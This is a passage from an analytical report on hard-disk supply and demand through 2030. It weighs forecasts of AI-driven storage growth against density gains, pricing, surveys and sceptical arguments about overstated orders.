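AI's projected 58% share in 2030 implies that demand from other uses will grow slowly. If total shipments grow by 25% a year, they will reach about 4,920 exabytes in 2030, of which AI would account for 2,860. Everything else would grow by less than 6% a year, half the average rate for all disks since 2012. WD's base case, which left out the effect of AI, was growth of 15% a year. If demand from other uses grew at that rate, AI's share would be 41%.

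The difference between those two shares is about 825 exabytes a year, or half the disk capacity that makers shipped in 2025. Much of it may depend on how analysts define AI demand. A video site needs more disks when its users upload AI-made clips, and a company may keep old records in case a model can use them later. An analyst could reasonably count each of these as AI demand or as ordinary growth.

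### Monroe's doubts about long-run growth

John Monroe expects slower growth than the makers do. In March 2026 he forecast disk shipments of about 4.7 zettabytes in 2031, which implies growth of 18% a year from Coughlin's total for 2026. He also expected that, because of the shortage, prices would no longer fall as low as they once did.

Monroe (2025), in *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before*, argued that growth of about 25% a year could not continue from 2031 to 2050. He projected that yearly shipments of storage for rarely used data would grow by only 14% a year, from 1.4 zettabytes in 2025 to 40 in 2050. At 25% a year, they would reach 370 zettabytes in 2050.

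Monroe has forecast a shortage too early before. *The Escalating Challenge of Preserving Enterprise Data* (Monroe, 2022) warned that storage makers' maximum output would fall far short of demand from 2022 to 2030. The slump of 2022 and 2023 followed almost immediately, and disks became scarce only in 2025.

### Will prices come down?

IDC expects prices to stay high until at least the second half of 2027, and new capacity from 2028 to stop them rising but not to lower them. Yezhkova and Seminara likewise expect no meaningful relief before 2028. These forecasts cover the storage systems that companies buy for their own data centres. The prices of these systems depend heavily on flash and DRAM.

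IDC published its outlook in October 2026, just before flash prices began to fall. TrendForce now expects average flash prices to fall 20–25% by the end of 2027, so IDC's forecast of "flat from 2028" may prove too pessimistic for flash.

IDC expects spending on these systems to grow by only 4.1% in 2027, to $45.2 billion. At the second-quarter 2026 price of $0.39 a gigabyte, that would buy about 116 exabytes, slightly less than the roughly 120 exabytes implied for 2026. That would be the second year in a row in which the amount of new capacity companies bought did not grow.

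Disk makers may be slow to pass lower costs on to buyers. WD expects its cost per terabyte to fall by about 10% a year, according to Quartr, but it sets prices by what a drive is worth to the customer. If prices stayed flat while costs fell at that rate, a gross margin of 50% would rise to 67% in four years. That margin would give Toshiba a strong incentive to undercut its two larger rivals.

### A balance for disk from 2026 to 2030

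If supply meets demand in 2026 at Coughlin's 2,017 exabytes, and demand then grows by 25% a year, makers would have to supply 1.25⁴ = 2.44 times as much in 2030 to keep up.

If makers build the same number of drives each year, with the same number of platters in each, supply grows only as fast as density. If density grows 11% a year, slightly faster than the 8.5% average from 2012 to 2025, supply multiplies by 1.52 over four years. At 20% a year, the top of the range Lantz expected from HAMR, it multiplies by 2.07.

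Makers could also build more drives. In a July 2026 article that Mizo News republished in Arabic, Coughlin forecast that the number of drives would grow by about 11% in total from 2026 to 2030, or perhaps by 30%. The table shows the balance in 2030 for each case.

| Yearly growth in density | Same number of drives | 11% more drives | 30% more drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,860 EB short | 1,530 EB short | 940 EB short |
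| 20% | 740 EB short | 280 EB short | 510 EB to spare |

To close the gap with extra drives alone, makers would need to produce 18% more drives if density grows quickly and 61% more if it grows slowly.

Coughlin's higher case rests on new capacity for making recording heads. Seagate is expanding its head plant in Minnesota. TDK, a Japanese company that supplies heads to Toshiba and sometimes to the other drive makers, is also expanding. Coughlin infers that Seagate could build more drives from late 2027 or 2028. Seagate says it has no plan to do so, and makers could instead use the extra heads in drives with more platters. If WD moved all its output from 11 platters to 14, world disk supply would rise by about 13%.

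WD's average drive would have to grow from 23 terabytes in mid-2026 to 56 in 2030 to meet the makers' forecasts without extra drives. Seagate expects its largest drive to hold 60 terabytes by 2029 or 2030, so on that schedule nearly all customers would have to buy the largest model by then.

Flash could fill the smaller gap, of 740 exabytes, only at great expense. That is 42% of the roughly 1,760 exabytes of flash that will ship in 2030 if shipments grow by 12% a year. It would cost $159 billion at the November 2026 spot price of about $215 a terabyte, compared with $14 billion for disks at Seagate's latest average price. According to 虎嗅网, buyers replace disks with SSDs when the price of SSDs falls to two or three times that of disks, far below the ratio in 2026.

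Tape is cheap enough to fill the 740-exabyte gap, but the industry is too small. At its usual growth rate, it would ship about 133 exabytes of uncompressed capacity in 2030. To cover the gap as well, shipments would have to grow by about 52% a year from 2024.

In practice, prices would rise until buyers wanted no more than makers could ship. As an illustration, if each 1% cut in supply raises the price by about 2%, the smaller gap would put prices nearly 40% above the level buyers had planned for, and the larger gap would make them 2.6 times that level. The difference between these results shows why the rate of density growth matters so much.

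Demand could already exceed supply in 2026. If customers are 300 exabytes short that year and this unmet demand also grows by 25% a year, each projected shortfall for 2030 would be about 730 exabytes larger.

### If AI spending falls

A fall in AI demand could turn the shortage into a surplus. The next table uses the same supply figures, with no extra drives, and Coughlin's split between AI and other uses.

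| AI demand for new disks in 2030 | Total demand | Density grows 11% a year | Density grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast, 2,860 EB | 4,920 EB | 1,860 EB short | 740 EB short |
| Half the forecast | 3,500 EB | 430 EB short | 690 EB to spare |
| Same as in 2026, 363 EB | 2,430 EB | 630 EB to spare | 1,750 EB to spare |

The last row depends heavily on how much demand counts as AI. If AI demand stayed at its 2026 level and other uses grew at WD's base rate of 15% a year, total demand would be about 3,260 exabytes. With slow density growth, disks would still fall about 190 exabytes short of that.

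A few companies' budgets could determine which row of the table proves correct. Google, Amazon and other large American cloud companies buy about 60% of nearline drives, according to TrendForce. Western Digital cites forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise 17%, from $700 billion in 2026 to $820 billion in 2027. TrendForce projected much faster growth, 98%, for 2026.

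WD argues that disk demand would hold up even if companies built fewer AI data centres, because the existing ones would keep producing data. It gives the example of a social media account that makes AI videos of podcasting dogs. WD estimates that at least seven copies of every video are stored, counting those in the AI system, in the creators' own storage and on five sites where they publish.

This is a good reason to think that disk sales wouldn't collapse, but it doesn't support growth of 25% a year. If existing AI data centres produce 300 exabytes worth keeping every year, their operators need 300 exabytes of new disk each year, plus replacements for old drives. Stored data keeps growing, but yearly sales of disks for new data stay the same. Those sales grow only if people use AI more each year or keep more of what it produces.

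### What buyers say in surveys

IDC surveyed 763 IT and business decision-makers in seven countries for a white paper that WD published. According to *AI drives enterprise storage demand as data piles up* (Lagonsin, 2026), 94.7% said their organisations had stored more data in the past 12 months because of AI. Of these, 61% said AI had increased their data by at least 25% in that year.

The question about the future sounds similar but covers a much longer period. In response, 74% said they expected their data to grow by at least 25% over the next three years, which averages out to a minimum of only 7.7% a year. Some may expect much faster growth, but this doesn't show that most companies expect to match the makers' forecast of 25% every year.

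The sample also favours high answers, because every respondent was directly responsible for AI infrastructure or storage decisions and the study concentrated on organisations already involved in AI. The study is therefore better evidence about companies that use AI heavily than about companies in general.

Western Digital's *WD Customer Survey Highlights Growing Focus on Scale, Economics, and Reliability* (2026) describes the company's other, smaller survey, of 200 of its largest customers, with 80 respondents representing organisations responsible for infrastructure and storage planning. It found that 87% gave priority to "capacity expansion and total cost of ownership (TCO) optimization". A customer trying to spend less on storage would fit that description as well as one trying to buy more.

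Two other surveys are less useful for estimating demand because their findings don't translate into a number of exabytes. Seagate's 2026 Data Infrastructure Readiness Report found that companies were moving from early AI projects to broader use, according to *AI's next infrastructure squeeze is storage* (Lee, 2026). WD cites a study by the research firm Omdia in which three-quarters of enterprises expected faster data growth over the next 24 months than in the previous 12.

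### Why plans overstate purchases

A company can truthfully report rapid data growth in a survey without buying more storage. Suppose it has 10 petabytes of capacity and uses 6. If its data grow by 25% a year, it needs 7.5 petabytes after one year and 9.4 after two, so it doesn't have to buy more until the third year.

The reported survey questions about data growth also don't state a price. In IDC's survey, 98.2% of respondents said total cost per terabyte was important or very important to their storage decisions, so many would presumably change their plans if disks cost twice as much. Managers who want a larger storage budget also have little reason to give a low estimate of data growth.

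Forecast shipments support the same conclusion, since IDC expects the capacity of external storage systems shipped in 2026 to fall. Surveys also usually give each company equal weight, although a hundred ordinary businesses may together buy fewer disks than Google.

Surveys can understate purchases for a time, though, when buyers order early to avoid higher prices.

### The sceptical case

Full order books until 2028 don't guarantee sales. According to Quartr's *Western Digital (WDC) J.P. Morgan 54th Annual Global Technology, Media and Communications*, WD's long-term agreements with its main customers run to 2027, 2028 or 2029, but they are not take-or-pay. They set volumes and prices, but customers don't have to pay for drives they decide not to take.

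Double ordering and stockpiling, the habits behind Monroe's Law, could therefore still be inflating demand. If 10% of orders in 2027 are precautionary and disappear in 2028, total orders would grow only 12 or 13% even if underlying demand grew 25%. Makers expecting a 25% increase could have unsold drives.

Seagate's customers were paying above the contract price and trying to extend their plans into 2029, 龙玥 reports. This is also evidence that the demand is real, because companies that expected the shortage to end soon would have less reason to do this. However, some may be paying extra to build up stocks.

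Some investors worry more about oversupply. Seagate's shares fell by more than 8% after hours in October despite results and forecasts that beat expectations, and Goldman Sachs cut its target price for WD over concerns about disk expansion, according to 鲍 and a linked headline. But Seagate's shares had risen by almost 150% that year, so they may have fallen only because investors already expected so much.

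Software could also reduce demand, especially while prices are high. If drives last five years, the world had about 6.1 zettabytes of disk in service at the end of 2025. Owners who deleted, compressed or deduplicated enough data to free 5% of that would gain about 305 exabytes, enough to cover the shortfall Dolphin Research forecasts for 2026. But they could do this only once with the same data, and demand would then resume growing from a lower level. More efficient KV caches would help less, because operators keep them mainly in flash and memory.

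### Observations that would settle the question

Several events over the next two years should show whether the shortage is likely to last.

| When | What to watch | Sign of a lasting shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | WD's HAMR drives | WD delays volume shipments |
| Through 2027 | Prices in renewed disk contracts | Prices per terabyte keep rising |
| End of 2027 | Average flash prices | They fall much less than the 20–25% forecast |
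| Late 2027 to early 2028 | Customer tests of Seagate's 5 TB platters | The tests start late or go badly |
| March 2028, the end of Toshiba's fiscal 2027 | Toshiba's disk expansion | Toshiba misses its target of doubling capacity, or doubles it without prices falling |
| During 2028 | Deliveries under long-term agreements | Customers take all the drives they reserved |

If disk prices fall while shipments grow by 25% or more, supply has caught up with strong demand. If prices fall while shipments grow slowly and makers' stocks of unsold drives rise, the sceptics were right about demand. If prices rise while shipments grow slowly, that would mean makers can't build enough capacity.

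Coughlin says that since the third quarter of 2025, Seagate and WD have made it difficult to work out how many drives they ship. Without reliable counts, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether makers are adding production or only raising density. His forecast that AI will account for 43% of disk capacity in 2028 will be even harder to check, because drive sales alone don't show what customers store.
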